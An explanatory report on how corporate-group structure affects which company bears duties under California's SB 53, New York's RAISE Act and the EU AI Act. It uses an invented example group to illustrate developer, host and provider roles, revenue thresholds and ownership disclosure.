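# Finding which companies in a corporate group control and host the most capable AI systems

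## Legal entities, corporate groups and the companies behind a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what the technology can do, though exact definitions differ. California and New York, whose disclosure laws put duties on the developers of such models, define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them by capability instead, and counts any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. The organisations that build these models are mostly groups of legally separate companies, and the company whose name appears on the product may neither own the computers nor hold the votes that decide what happens to the model. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to a legal duty, or to find out where a model is hosted, has to work out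 which company does what, and that requires some knowledge of company law.

### Companies, groups and owners

A legal entity is an organization that can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The limited company is the most familiar kind. A brand, division or research team inside a company is not a legal entity, even if it is well known.

Shareholders own a company, and their shares usually carry votes for the board of directors, which appoints the managers. A shareholder can itself be a company. A company that controls another is its parent, and the controlled company is a subsidiary, which may have subsidiaries of its own. The ultimate parent is the parent that no other company controls. It forms a corporate group with all the companies it controls, directly or through subsidiaries.

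Tarn Holdings is the parent company of an invented corporate group. It has a board and a bank account, but no researchers or computers. It owns all of Tarn Lab, which employs the researchers, and 75 percent of Tarn Data Centres, which owns buildings full of chips. A pension fund owns the other 25 percent. Overby Cloud, an outside company that rents computers to many customers, has a contract with Tarn Lab and owns 15 percent of the shares in Tarn Holdings. The founder, Ida Lind, owns only 20 percent of Tarn Holdings, but each of her shares carries six votes and everyone else's carries one, so she casts 60 percent of the votes.

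Each law sets its own test for which companies in this chart control others. US merger law has one of the more mechanical tests. Under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules, as amended to 1987, an entity controls a company if it holds half or more of the voting securities or has a contractual power to name half or more of the directors. Tarn Holdings therefore controls both of its subsidiaries, while Overby, with its 15 percent, does not control any of the companies. Tarn Lab and Tarn Data Centres are also affiliates of each other because the same parent controls both, which lawyers call being under common control.

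Even a mechanical test gives some surprising results. The FTC's examples include a company with two ultimate parents, each holding exactly half. The rules also count a natural person as an entity, so Ida Lind, who has most of the votes, would be the "ultimate parent entity" of the Tarn companies, although in ordinary usage the term would refer to Tarn Holdings.

US securities law defines control more loosely, as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, "by contract, or otherwise" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), and sets no percentage threshold. The FTC's examples treat a 30 percent shareholder as having no control, but that shareholder might well have control under this definition if thousands of small investors held the other shares. A company with no shares but a sufficiently strong contract might also have control. The disclosure laws for AI developers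 have their own wording on affiliates, and the term does not necessarily cover the same companies in each statute.

The last term, beneficial owner, causes the most confusion because it has two meanings. The name in a share register may belong to a nominee, someone who holds the shares and votes them on another's instructions. *Unmasking Control*, the International Monetary Fund's guide for governments that want to trace owners, uses "beneficial owner" to mean the person behind all such arrangements, who is always a human being. In that sense, the beneficial owner of the Tarn group is Ida Lind. US securities filings use the definition in the eCFR's *Determination of beneficial owner*, which covers any person, including a company, who has or shares the power to vote or sell a share, or has the right to acquire such power within sixty days. Overby Cloud is a beneficial owner of Tarn Holdings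 shares under that definition. A fund manager listed as "beneficial owner" of a tenth of an AI company can vote or sell the shares, but the money invested may belong to others.

Governments often struggle to identify the people who ultimately own a company. According to the IMF, assessors had examined 120 countries and jurisdictions against the international standard for transparency of company ownership by February 2022, and had rated none fully compliant.

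### Why the law keeps the companies apart

Courts normally treat each company in a group as a separate legal person, with its own property, duties and debts. They do this because people invest more readily when they can lose only what they put in, and because lenders want to know which assets back a loan.

The US Supreme Court stated in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003) that owning a subsidiary's shares does not make a parent the owner of the subsidiary's assets, still less of the assets of the subsidiary's own subsidiaries. The case concerned companies that the state of Israel had owned only through other companies, and the Court held that this indirect ownership did not make them instruments of the state under the statute at issue. By the same logic, Tarn Holdings does not own any chips.

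The rule for debts and wrongs is similar. According to *United States* (2021), the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's guide to parent-company liability, the general principle in US federal courts is that a parent is not liable for its subsidiaries' acts. A claimant who wants to hold the parent liable has to show that the subsidiary was its agent or alter ego, and the threshold is high. Some courts have dismissed whole cases because the claimant did not include the subsidiary in the suit. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2019) explains that, where liability for industrial pollution is truly limited, a parent bears no clean-up costs beyond the value of its subsidiary's assets.

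An exception applies when a parent itself helps run its subsidiary's operations. In *U.S. v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 case about toxic waste, the Supreme Court held that a parent that actively took part in running its subsidiary's facility, and exercised control over those operations, may be directly liable as an operator. The parent is then liable for its own conduct, and the two companies remain legally separate. The Court was interpreting one environmental statute, so the ruling does not settle how the law applies to AI. But its distinction between owning a company and running that company's facility is useful for a lab whose parent's executives direct the training runs.

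The law can sometimes look past the subsidiary. Pargendler (2024) argues that lawyers have repeatedly conflated two senses of "separate": distinct and insulated. A company is distinct from its shareholders because rights and duties attach to it in its own name, but it does not follow that it is, or should be, insulated from them in every context. If she is right, nothing in the idea of a company prevents a legislature from counting a group's revenue together or placing a duty on the parent. Whether it has done so depends on the text of the particular law.

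### From training to release

To build a frontier model, developers and data workers first collect text and other material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. Developers then pre-train the model on this data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Further training, called post-training, adapts the model to particular uses. It needs less computing than pre-training but much more human labour.

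The weights are then stored, usually as files in a data centre and often in several copies. Running the model means loading a copy onto chips and sending it requests. The developer's own staff are usually the first to do this, which is called internal deployment. This stage can last for some time. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). A developer may also keep a model in-house permanently. If it sells access, it normally builds the model into a product with a chat window, filters and other software, or lets other companies send requests to the model from their own products. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download.

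Different companies can carry out these steps. Some developers pre-train on their own computers and others on a specialised supplier's, and different developers sometimes carry out successive stages. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the developer, which makes the model, from the host, which runs it and receives the usage data, and from the application provider, whose product the public sees. The French company Mistral developed Mistral Large, which Microsoft hosts on its own servers. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT, though it may rent the servers.

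### Four questions

To describe who is behind a model, an investigator needs to find out who trained it, who holds the weights and runs it, who owns the machines, and who can decide to train, release or stop it.

More than one company may have trained a model, since one may do the pre-training and another the post-training. Brundage and colleagues count as developers both those who train a model from scratch and those who significantly extend what an existing model can do. They do not count a company that only hosts a training service that customers use to adapt a model. So owning the computers used for training does not by itself make a company the trainer.

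The company that holds a model's weights usually also runs the model, but not always. A storage company, for example, may keep a backup that it never loads onto a chip. Different companies may also run the same model in several places at once, so a model can have more than one host. Legal title to the weights may belong to a different company, because a group can place its intellectual property in one company and license it to another.

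Ownership of the machines, which looks like the simplest of the four, gets complicated when a cloud company leases its chips from a financing company or its building from a landlord. The owner can switch the machines off, although a lease or service contract may restrict that power.

The power to decide is the hardest to establish from outside. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control as identifiable people being able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system while stopping still makes a difference, and being held accountable if they fail to. They separate the technical ability to stop a system from the authority to use that ability, and argue that in today's industry different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. This standard is more demanding than that of company law. An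 ownership chart can show which board has final authority, but not whether anyone on it would hear of a problem in time.

In the Tarn group, suppose that Tarn Lab trains a model, lets staff use it for some months, and then sells access to the public through Overby. The work and the machines divide like this:

| Step | Company that does it | Owner of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Tarn Lab | Tarn Data Centres |
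| Storing the weights | Tarn Lab (main copy); Overby Cloud (second copy) | Tarn Data Centres; Overby Cloud |
| Running the model for staff | Tarn Lab | Tarn Data Centres |
| Running the model for customers | Overby Cloud, under contract to Tarn Lab | Overby Cloud |

Several people and companies hold different powers over a model, so one column cannot record who decides. The head of Tarn Lab can ordinarily halt a training run. Tarn Holdings, as the lab's only shareholder, can replace the lab's directors and through them its head, and Ida Lind can outvote everyone else at Tarn Holdings. Overby may have a contractual right to suspend its service, which would cut off the public but not staff. Tarn Data Centres could turn off the power, but its directors are unlikely to do so against the wishes of Tarn Holdings, which owns three-quarters of its shares. The pension fund can do very little. If the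 board of Tarn Holdings had privately resolved that no model may go on sale without its approval, the chart would not show it.

### What goes wrong when the answer is wrong

A law could place a duty on a company with no power over the model. Suppose it required whoever runs a model for customers to assess and correct its dangerous abilities. In the example, that company is Overby Cloud, which has usage data but no training records and, unless the contract provides for it, no right to alter the weights. Overby could stop serving the model but could not make it safer, and the copy at Tarn Data Centres would keep running.

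The other danger is that a duty applies to nobody. A rule that applies only on public release would not cover the months when only Tarn Lab's staff had access to the model. Pistillo regards it as an open question how far the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. Corporate groups make the question harder because a sister company is part of the same group but a different legal person. If staff at Tarn Data Centres use the model too, someone has to decide whether it has left the developer.

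Size thresholds can fail in the same way. If Overby collects the customers' payments and passes most of the money to Tarn Holdings, Tarn Lab may look like a small company on paper. The California and New York laws address this by counting a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates. Penalties are harder to fix this way, because a fine on Tarn Lab is limited in practice to what Tarn Lab can pay. That may be very little if the group keeps its cash in the holding company and its chips in the data-centre company.

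## Which entity the disclosure laws name

California and New York require disclosure from whoever trains a frontier model. The rest of the corporate group matters mainly because affiliates' revenue helps determine whether the developer counts as "large", and a large developer has considerably more duties than a small one. The European Union bases its duties on the sale of the model instead, so one subsidiary can be responsible under California's law and another subsidiary of the same group under the EU's.

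California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form on 27 March 2026. According to The Paypers' trade-press report *New York RAISE Act*, SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York replaced its definition of a large developer, which was based on computing power, with California's revenue test. The core definitions are now almost identical, so most of what follows about SB 53 also applies to New York.

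### Who counts as a frontier developer

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person "who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. That person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to reach 10^26 operations.

Because intention is enough, a company can become a frontier developer on the day a large training run begins, well before it has a model to sell. The test depends on using computers, not owning them, so a lab that rents all its chips can be a frontier developer. A supplier that only rents chips out would not be one on an ordinary reading, because it is not training anything. The definition includes companies that have already trained a frontier model, so a company remains a frontier developer after it hands the weights to someone else. The new holder does not become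 one unless it trains the model further.

In the Tarn group, then, Tarn Lab is a frontier developer. Tarn Data Centres, which owns the chips, is not, and neither is Overby Cloud, which runs the model for customers.

Tarn Holdings is the hard case. If its board tells Tarn Lab to start a training run and pays for it, Tarn Holdings has arguably "initiated" the training. But it has no computers or researchers, so it is doubtful that it "used" any computing power, unless its subsidiaries' use counts as its own. A court might apply the distinction in *Bestfoods* between owning a subsidiary and running its operations. Approving a budget would then not make Tarn Holdings a developer, but having its own executives plan and direct the run might. SB 53 does not limit a model to one developer, so a court could decide that parent and subsidiary both qualify.

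Overby Cloud more clearly does not have to publish transparency reports. A frontier developer must publish one whenever it deploys a new frontier model, which means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Overby does this every time it serves a customer, but the requirement applies only to frontier developers, so Tarn Lab still has to publish the report.

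Incident reporting follows the same pattern, with a worse result. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended that September, describes a deadline of fifteen days after the developer discovers a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Suppose thieves copy the weights from Overby's servers and use the model in a way that injures someone, which would count as a critical safety incident. SB 53 does not oblige Overby to report the theft, or even to tell Tarn Lab about it, and Tarn Lab's fifteen days would not start until it found out. New York's deadline is 72 hours, but it also starts only when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Tarn Lab could close the gap by writing a notification clause into its hosting contract, though neither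 law requires one.

Neither legislature defined "third party", so it is unclear whether a sister company counts as one. Suppose Tarn Lab lets engineers at its sister company, Tarn Data Centres, use an unreleased model. Tarn Data Centres is a separate legal person, so on a strict reading this is deployment, and Tarn Lab must publish a report. If a sister company is not a third party, this is internal use, and Tarn Lab does not have to publish anything. A large developer would still have to send the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments, but a smaller one would not.

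An outsider also cannot always tell from the published documents which company is the frontier developer. The transparency report has to give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but not the company's registered name. A developer could therefore meet these requirements with a document that gives only a brand name. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no equivalent of New York's ownership filing.

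### Counting the group's revenue

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same person. Control may be direct or through intermediaries, such as a chain of holding companies. Neither law defines control, which leaves open whether to use a mechanical test, like the FTC's half-the-votes rule, or the looser test in securities law.

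Suppose Tarn Lab earns $80 million a year, and Tarn Data Centres, which also rents chips to outside customers, earns $450 million. Tarn Holdings controls both companies, so they are affiliates. Their combined revenue is $530 million, which makes Tarn Lab a large frontier developer. All of Tarn Data Centres' revenue counts, even though a pension fund owns a quarter of that company.

Tarn Lab must therefore write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document setting out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It must also summarise its risk assessments in its transparency reports. Tarn Data Centres has none of these duties, even though its revenue put the lab over the threshold.

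Some published summaries of the RAISE Act leave out affiliates when they describe the revenue threshold. The Paypers says the law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm Davis Polk and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, also describe the threshold without mentioning affiliates. A researcher relying on any of these summaries would look up Tarn Lab's $80 million in revenue and wrongly conclude that the heavier duties did not apply.

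Suppose Tarn Holdings sells Tarn Data Centres to an unrelated buyer on 30 June 2027. Tarn Lab will fall below the revenue threshold, even if the sale changes nothing about the model or the people working on it. The date when this happens is unclear, because the laws specify which year's revenue counts but not when a company has to be an affiliate. If only current affiliates count, Tarn Lab stops being large on the day of the sale. If the affiliates of the revenue year count, it stays large until the end of 2027, and in 2028 someone would have to decide how to treat Tarn Data Centres' revenue from the first half of 2027, when it still belonged to the group. Half a year of that revenue is $225 million, which with the lab's own $80 million makes $305 million.

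The term "gross revenues" is also hard to apply, because part of what Tarn Data Centres earns may be rent that Tarn Lab pays it for chips. Consolidated accounts exclude sales between companies in the same group. If Tarn Lab pays its sister company $40 million a year, the group's revenue from outsiders is only $490 million. Neither law provides for that deduction, and the word "gross" suggests it isn't allowed, but a developer just over the threshold would have good reason to argue for it.

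Companies that have nothing to do with AI can also count as affiliates through common control. New York's definition of a person includes individuals, so if Ida Lind, who controls Tarn Holdings, also controlled a shipping company with $600 million in revenue, the shipping company would be Tarn Lab's affiliate. Tarn Lab would then be large whether or not the group kept its data centres.

| Situation | Revenue that counts | Is Tarn Lab large? |
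|---|---|---|
| Tarn Lab alone | $80 million | No |
| Tarn Lab and Tarn Data Centres | $530 million | Yes |
| The same, without the $40 million that passes between them | $490 million | No |
| In 2028, counting Tarn Data Centres for half of 2027 | $305 million | No |
| Tarn Lab and Ida Lind's shipping company, after the sale | $680 million | Yes |

The missing definition matters in cases like that of Overby Cloud, which has a hosting contract and owns 15 percent of Tarn Holdings. If the looser securities test applied and the contract gave Overby real power over Tarn Holdings' management, all of Overby's revenue would count towards the lab's total. Cloud companies that invest in labs tend to be very large, so one clause in an unpublished contract could determine whether a small lab counts as a large frontier developer.

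The classification matters particularly in New York, where the Attorney General can seek penalties only from large frontier developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act bars every frontier developer from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the Attorney General can seek penalties for them only from large developers. A lab that drops below $500 million because its parent sold a sister company still owes transparency and incident reports in New York, but no longer faces these penalties.

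### When two companies train one model

The laws add up affiliates' revenue but do not clearly add up their computing power.

Suppose Tarn Lab pre-trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations. Tarn Studio, another subsidiary of Tarn Holdings, post-trains it with a further 0.5 × 10^26 and releases it. The total is 1.3 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

There is little doubt that the finished model is a frontier model, because the definition counts the compute used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a policy organisation's explanation of the law, also treats the compute threshold as cumulative.

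The definition of a frontier developer, however, depends on the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use. Tarn Lab used 0.8 × 10^26 and Tarn Studio 0.5 × 10^26. Neither reached the threshold alone, so on a literal reading the group has released a frontier model that has no frontier developer, and no company has to report on it.

The best argument for the literal reading is that the California legislature included "together with its affiliates" in the revenue test for a large frontier developer but left those words out of the definition of a frontier developer a few lines earlier. Courts often treat such an omission as deliberate.

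A regulator could answer that the threshold a person has to meet is the one in the definition of the model, which already includes the original run. Tarn Studio, which made the last modification, would then be responsible for all 1.3 × 10^26 operations. This would close the gap, but it would also cover companies that did very little. A start-up that added 0.01 × 10^26 operations to someone else's model of 0.995 × 10^26 would become a frontier developer after doing about one percent of the work.

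The answer might also depend on who planned and directed the training. If Tarn Lab planned both stages from the start and Tarn Studio followed its instructions, Tarn Lab arguably initiated the whole training and intended to use all of the computing power, with its sister company as a contractor. That argument fails if Tarn Studio picked up a finished model and decided for itself what to do with it. The evidence would be in project plans and internal messages, which outsiders do not normally see.

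New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a person to include a joint venture, a syndicate and any "group of persons acting in concert". Two sister companies carrying out successive stages of one project fit that description well, and together they used 1.3 × 10^26 operations. The group would then be the frontier developer, though the Act does not specify which company would have to file the reports or pay a fine. California's position is less certain because SB 53 does not define "person", so the same facts could well produce a frontier developer in New York and none in California.

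An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, had a more precise rule for modified models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Tarn Studio's 5 × 10^25 operations exceed the fine-tuning threshold, but the rule would not have applied because Tarn Lab's original model, at 0.8 × 10^26, was not a covered model.

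California can change its definitions only through the legislature. According to the committee's analysis of SB 53, an earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation who counted as a developer. Legislators replaced that power with an annual report in which the state's Department of Technology recommends whether to update the definitions. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the factors the department must consider, including how far a person can determine whether it is a frontier developer and the "external verifiability" of that status. The status is hard to verify externally under the present definitions because developers need not publish their operation counts or the revenue of their privately held affiliates. The split-training example shows that even someone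 with both figures might not be able to determine it.

### New York's disclosure statement

New York, unlike California, requires large frontier developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners. The requirement is in General Business Law section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026), which takes effect with the rest of the Act. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current statement on file with the office in the state's Department of Financial Services that administers the Act. It must also pay a share of the office's running costs.

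The statement gives the developer's identity, every name under which it does business, its principal address and the address of each office in New York State. It also lists the developer's main owners and three contacts who can answer official inquiries. The list of business names is particularly useful for finding out who is behind a model, because it ties brands to a legal entity. Section 1428 does not require the developer to list its affiliates, although their revenue may be the only reason it has to file. It also does not require the location of the weights, the name of the compute supplier or the address of any data centre.

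If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of the developer. It must also list anyone who held that much at any time in the preceding five years, including owners of predecessor companies. A statement filed on 1 January 2027 would therefore go back to the start of 2022 and include an early investor who sold a 5 percent stake in 2024. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only current owners of 50 percent or more.

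These two rules overlap. A private lab that belongs to a listed technology company meets the condition for the 5 percent list because the developer is private, and for the 50 percent list because its ultimate parent is public. Read literally, the rules require it to file both, which makes the shorter list pointless in that case. A lab's lawyers would argue that the legislature must have meant the lighter rule to apply to listed groups, whose large shareholders already appear in securities filings. But the 50 percent rule would still have some use on the literal reading, since it would apply to a developer that is itself listed and has no private parent. Morrison Foerster's summary repeats both rules without resolving the overlap, and Wiley's mentions only the list for private companies.

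The meaning of "beneficially own" may matter more than the percentages. The RAISE Act does not define the term, and who beneficially owns a subsidiary like Tarn Lab depends greatly on the method used. One method multiplies shareholdings down the chain, so a shareholder with 15 percent of a parent that owns all of a lab owns 15 percent of the lab. Under the other, which is closer to the securities definition, the owner is whoever has the power to vote or sell the lab's own shares.

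| Owner | Stake in Tarn Lab, multiplied down the chain | Power to vote or sell Tarn Lab's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn Holdings | 100 percent | All of them |
| Ida Lind | 20 percent | All of them, through her control of Tarn Holdings |
| Overby Cloud | 15 percent | None |

If the state multiplies stakes, the 5 percent list for Tarn Lab includes Lind and Overby, but the 50 percent list shows only Tarn Holdings and omits Lind, the one person who controls the group. If the state looks for voting power, Lind appears on both lists, and Overby, a substantial investor that also hosts the model, appears on neither. An investigator would therefore need to know which method a developer had used before treating a name's absence from the list as evidence.

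Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the reported information materially changes or the frontier model changes owner. A change of owner would trigger renewal even if Tarn Lab assigned the weights to a sister company that holds the group's intellectual property, so the rule could expose a transfer that leaves the list of shareholders unchanged. But the new statement might reveal little, because it does not have to name the model's owner.

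The office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, without their contact details. Section 1428 does not require it to publish the ownership lists, but it expressly bars publication only of the contact information. A journalist may be able to get the ownership lists by requesting the disclosure statements under New York's freedom-of-information law. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from that law, but not disclosure statements, so the state would have to rely on a general exemption, such as the one for trade secrets, to refuse.

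The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid share of costs. The same daily penalty applies to leaving false information uncorrected. A full year's default would cost $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of revenue for a developer just over the $500 million line. Wiley's alert reads the Attorney General's larger penalties as also applying to a missing disclosure statement. The Act's text supports that reading, since those penalties cover failure to "publish or transmit" any document the Act requires. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late 2026, treats the daily penalty and the Attorney General's penalties as separate provisions. The daily penalty alone would be little financial deterrent to a large developer, but the Attorney General's penalties of $1 million and then $3 million, along with a lawsuit, would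 be harder to ignore.

The daily penalty is also worded more broadly than the duty to file. Only a large frontier developer has to file, but the penalty clause begins with "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a model without a current filing. If Overby Cloud ran Tarn Lab's model on servers in New York and Tarn Lab had not filed, Overby probably would not be liable, because the clause refers to a disclosure "as required by this section" and the section requires nothing from hosts. Overby could still easily check the published list before agreeing to host the model.

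In September 2026, Hochul appointed the first full-time official of New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which runs the scheme, according to *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a report by the local radio station WRFA. The National Law Review guide describes a working online portal, an instruction to register by 1 January 2027, and guidance that large developers should file their summaries of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter. It mentions no rule defining control, beneficial ownership or the date for counting affiliates. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against companies that fail to register would work.

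DIGIT could settle most of these questions itself. The RAISE Act lets it adopt rules, and section 1428 lets it decide the form of the statement and require further information in it. DIGIT could ask all developers for a group chart, the names of the affiliates whose revenue they counted and the names of the companies that run their models. The National Law Review guide already advises developers to record their computing assumptions, affiliate revenue and connections to New York in an internal memorandum. That memorandum would hold much of what an investigator wants to know, but the Act does not currently require anyone to file it.

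Federal law does not fill these gaps. The RAISE Act allows DIGIT to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but Davis Polk observed in 2026 that none existed.

### The provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A company that commissions a model and sells it there under its own name is therefore a provider, and the company that trained it generally isn't one unless it also markets the model.

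Suppose Tarn Lab trains a model in California, and its Irish subsidiary, Tarn Europe, sells it to European customers under the Tarn name. Under EU law, Tarn Europe is the provider if it commissioned the model and markets it as its own product, but Tarn Lab is the provider if Tarn Europe is only its sales agent. Customers see the same brand in both cases, so the answer depends on contracts within the group, and perhaps on which company has the right to use the trademark. California would treat Tarn Lab as the responsible company either way. A provider outside the EU must generally appoint an authorised representative inside it, so European regulators should have a contact there even if Tarn Lab is the provider.

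The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give examples of who the provider is. If a company has another company develop a model and then places that model on the market, the first company is the provider. If a developer uploads a model to someone else's online repository, the developer is the provider, not the repository's owner. A host therefore does not take on the provider's duties merely by holding the weights, and the result in California is similar.

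The guidelines are more definite than either state's law on the split-training example. They treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Tarn Studio added 0.5 × 10^26 operations to Tarn Lab's 0.8 × 10^26, which is over 60 percent, so it would be the provider of the new version if it placed that version on the market. The two companies' totals would also exceed the EU's size threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and adds further duties. Tarn Lab's original model alone used eight times that many.

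A rule based only on computing power can still identify the wrong company, because a small amount of training can make a model much more dangerous. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue that it is still quite unclear when a company that adapts a model stops being a professional user and becomes a provider. They rank the ways of adapting a model from the lightest, writing prompts, to fine-tuning and distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. They propose a test that combines a computing threshold with "consequence scanning", a check for risks the change has introduced or made worse. They would also treat the new provider as the manufacturer under EU product-liability law, so that one company has both roles.

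Hacker and Holweg's proposals would help with the problem of evidence. They recommend keeping a copy of the base model so that, when the adapted version does something harmful, engineers can test whether the original does the same. In the Tarn group, this would show whether a fault came from Tarn Lab or Tarn Studio, provided the group had not overwritten the earlier weights. They also propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. It would record each model's successive developers, which neither state's law requires anyone to disclose.

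The AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is uncertain whether this means the turnover of the provider alone or of its whole corporate group. EU competition law fines "undertakings", a term that treats a parent and the subsidiaries it directs as one economic unit, and bases the maximum fine on the whole unit's turnover. The AI Act uses "undertaking" in its general article on penalties, but its article on general-purpose models refers only to the providers and "their" turnover.

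Whether the maximum fine depends on the provider's turnover or the whole group's makes little difference when the group is modest in size. If Tarn Lab were the provider, 3 percent of its €80 million turnover would be €2.4 million, so the €15 million ceiling would apply. Using the group's turnover of €530 million, the ceiling would be €15.9 million. But if a lab of the same size belonged to a group with €100 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €15 million based on the lab's turnover and €3 billion based on the group's.

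## Whether duties should fall on the model, the company or the group

California and New York laws start from the model and then identify the company that trained it. As the split-training example showed, this can leave no company responsible for a frontier model. Some scholars would instead start from the company and regulate everything a large AI developer does, regardless of which of its models meet a threshold. EU law on large online platforms goes further and starts from the whole group.

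### Starting from the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for basing regulation on the company. Its argument begins with o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and had trained to work through a problem before answering. o1 beat other frontier models at mathematics and coding without the enormous training run that many people had expected. The smaller o1-mini also beat many frontier models at both, and it almost certainly fell below the training threshold in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed that month. Such models perform better when they get more computing power while answering, which a training threshold does not measure.

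Training compute is also hard to define. A legislature would have to decide whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or the part of a training run that crashed and had to be restarted. If a model keeps learning after release, all of its use might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions can be answered, but they expect states to answer them differently and companies to stay just below the thresholds.

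A law could avoid the proxy by naming dangerous abilities and regulating any model that has them, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. If the law regulates uses instead, a customer can hardly detect or repair a tendency to deceive that arose during training. Regulating uses can also burden far more businesses. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a Texas bill of this type might have required a company to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

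Rules that apply to each model separately would miss dangers that do not come from any single model. A developer may guard a valuable training method badly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It may also own a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it, and the risk may come from using them together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest a trigger based on spending. Their sample text covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A threshold this high would spare start-ups. They expect it to need less updating than a compute threshold, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do. They also consider a hybrid, in which training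 one model with more than 10^26 operations would make a developer responsible for all its risky activities. SB 53 is close to that hybrid but adds a revenue test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main analogy is with finance and insurance. The United States regulates many financial firms as companies, often with stricter rules for larger ones, but it regulates medicines product by product. After a medicine leaves the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, since its developer has to keep defending it against new attacks.

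### Starting from the model

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. The result was Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, who describe four kinds of threshold:

| Kind | What it could measure in AI | Comparable rule in another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Partial exemption from US injury records for businesses with at most 10 employees |
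| Cost | Computing power or money spent on training | Air-pollution permits for plants emitting 100 or 250 tons a year |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU duties for platforms with 45 million monthly users |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a kind of measure that matches the law's purpose, then considering when it can be taken, how hard it is to take and whether an outsider could check it. Training compute does fairly well on these criteria. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, while test scores come only after training and user numbers only after release. The data centre's operator may also be able to confirm it, although that is a weaker check when the operator is a sister company, as Tarn Data Centres is. Bommasani and colleagues advise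 against using compute alone and see it as an easy first filter.

They are more critical of generic developer thresholds. A size threshold could miss companies like China's DeepSeek, which built an influential model despite being small, and even OpenAI and Anthropic can look small by headcount. It could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is less likely to cover such companies, because spending on general-purpose AI research is specific to the industry. But they concede that it would still miss some developers if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, and they have no very good answer for regulating those developers.

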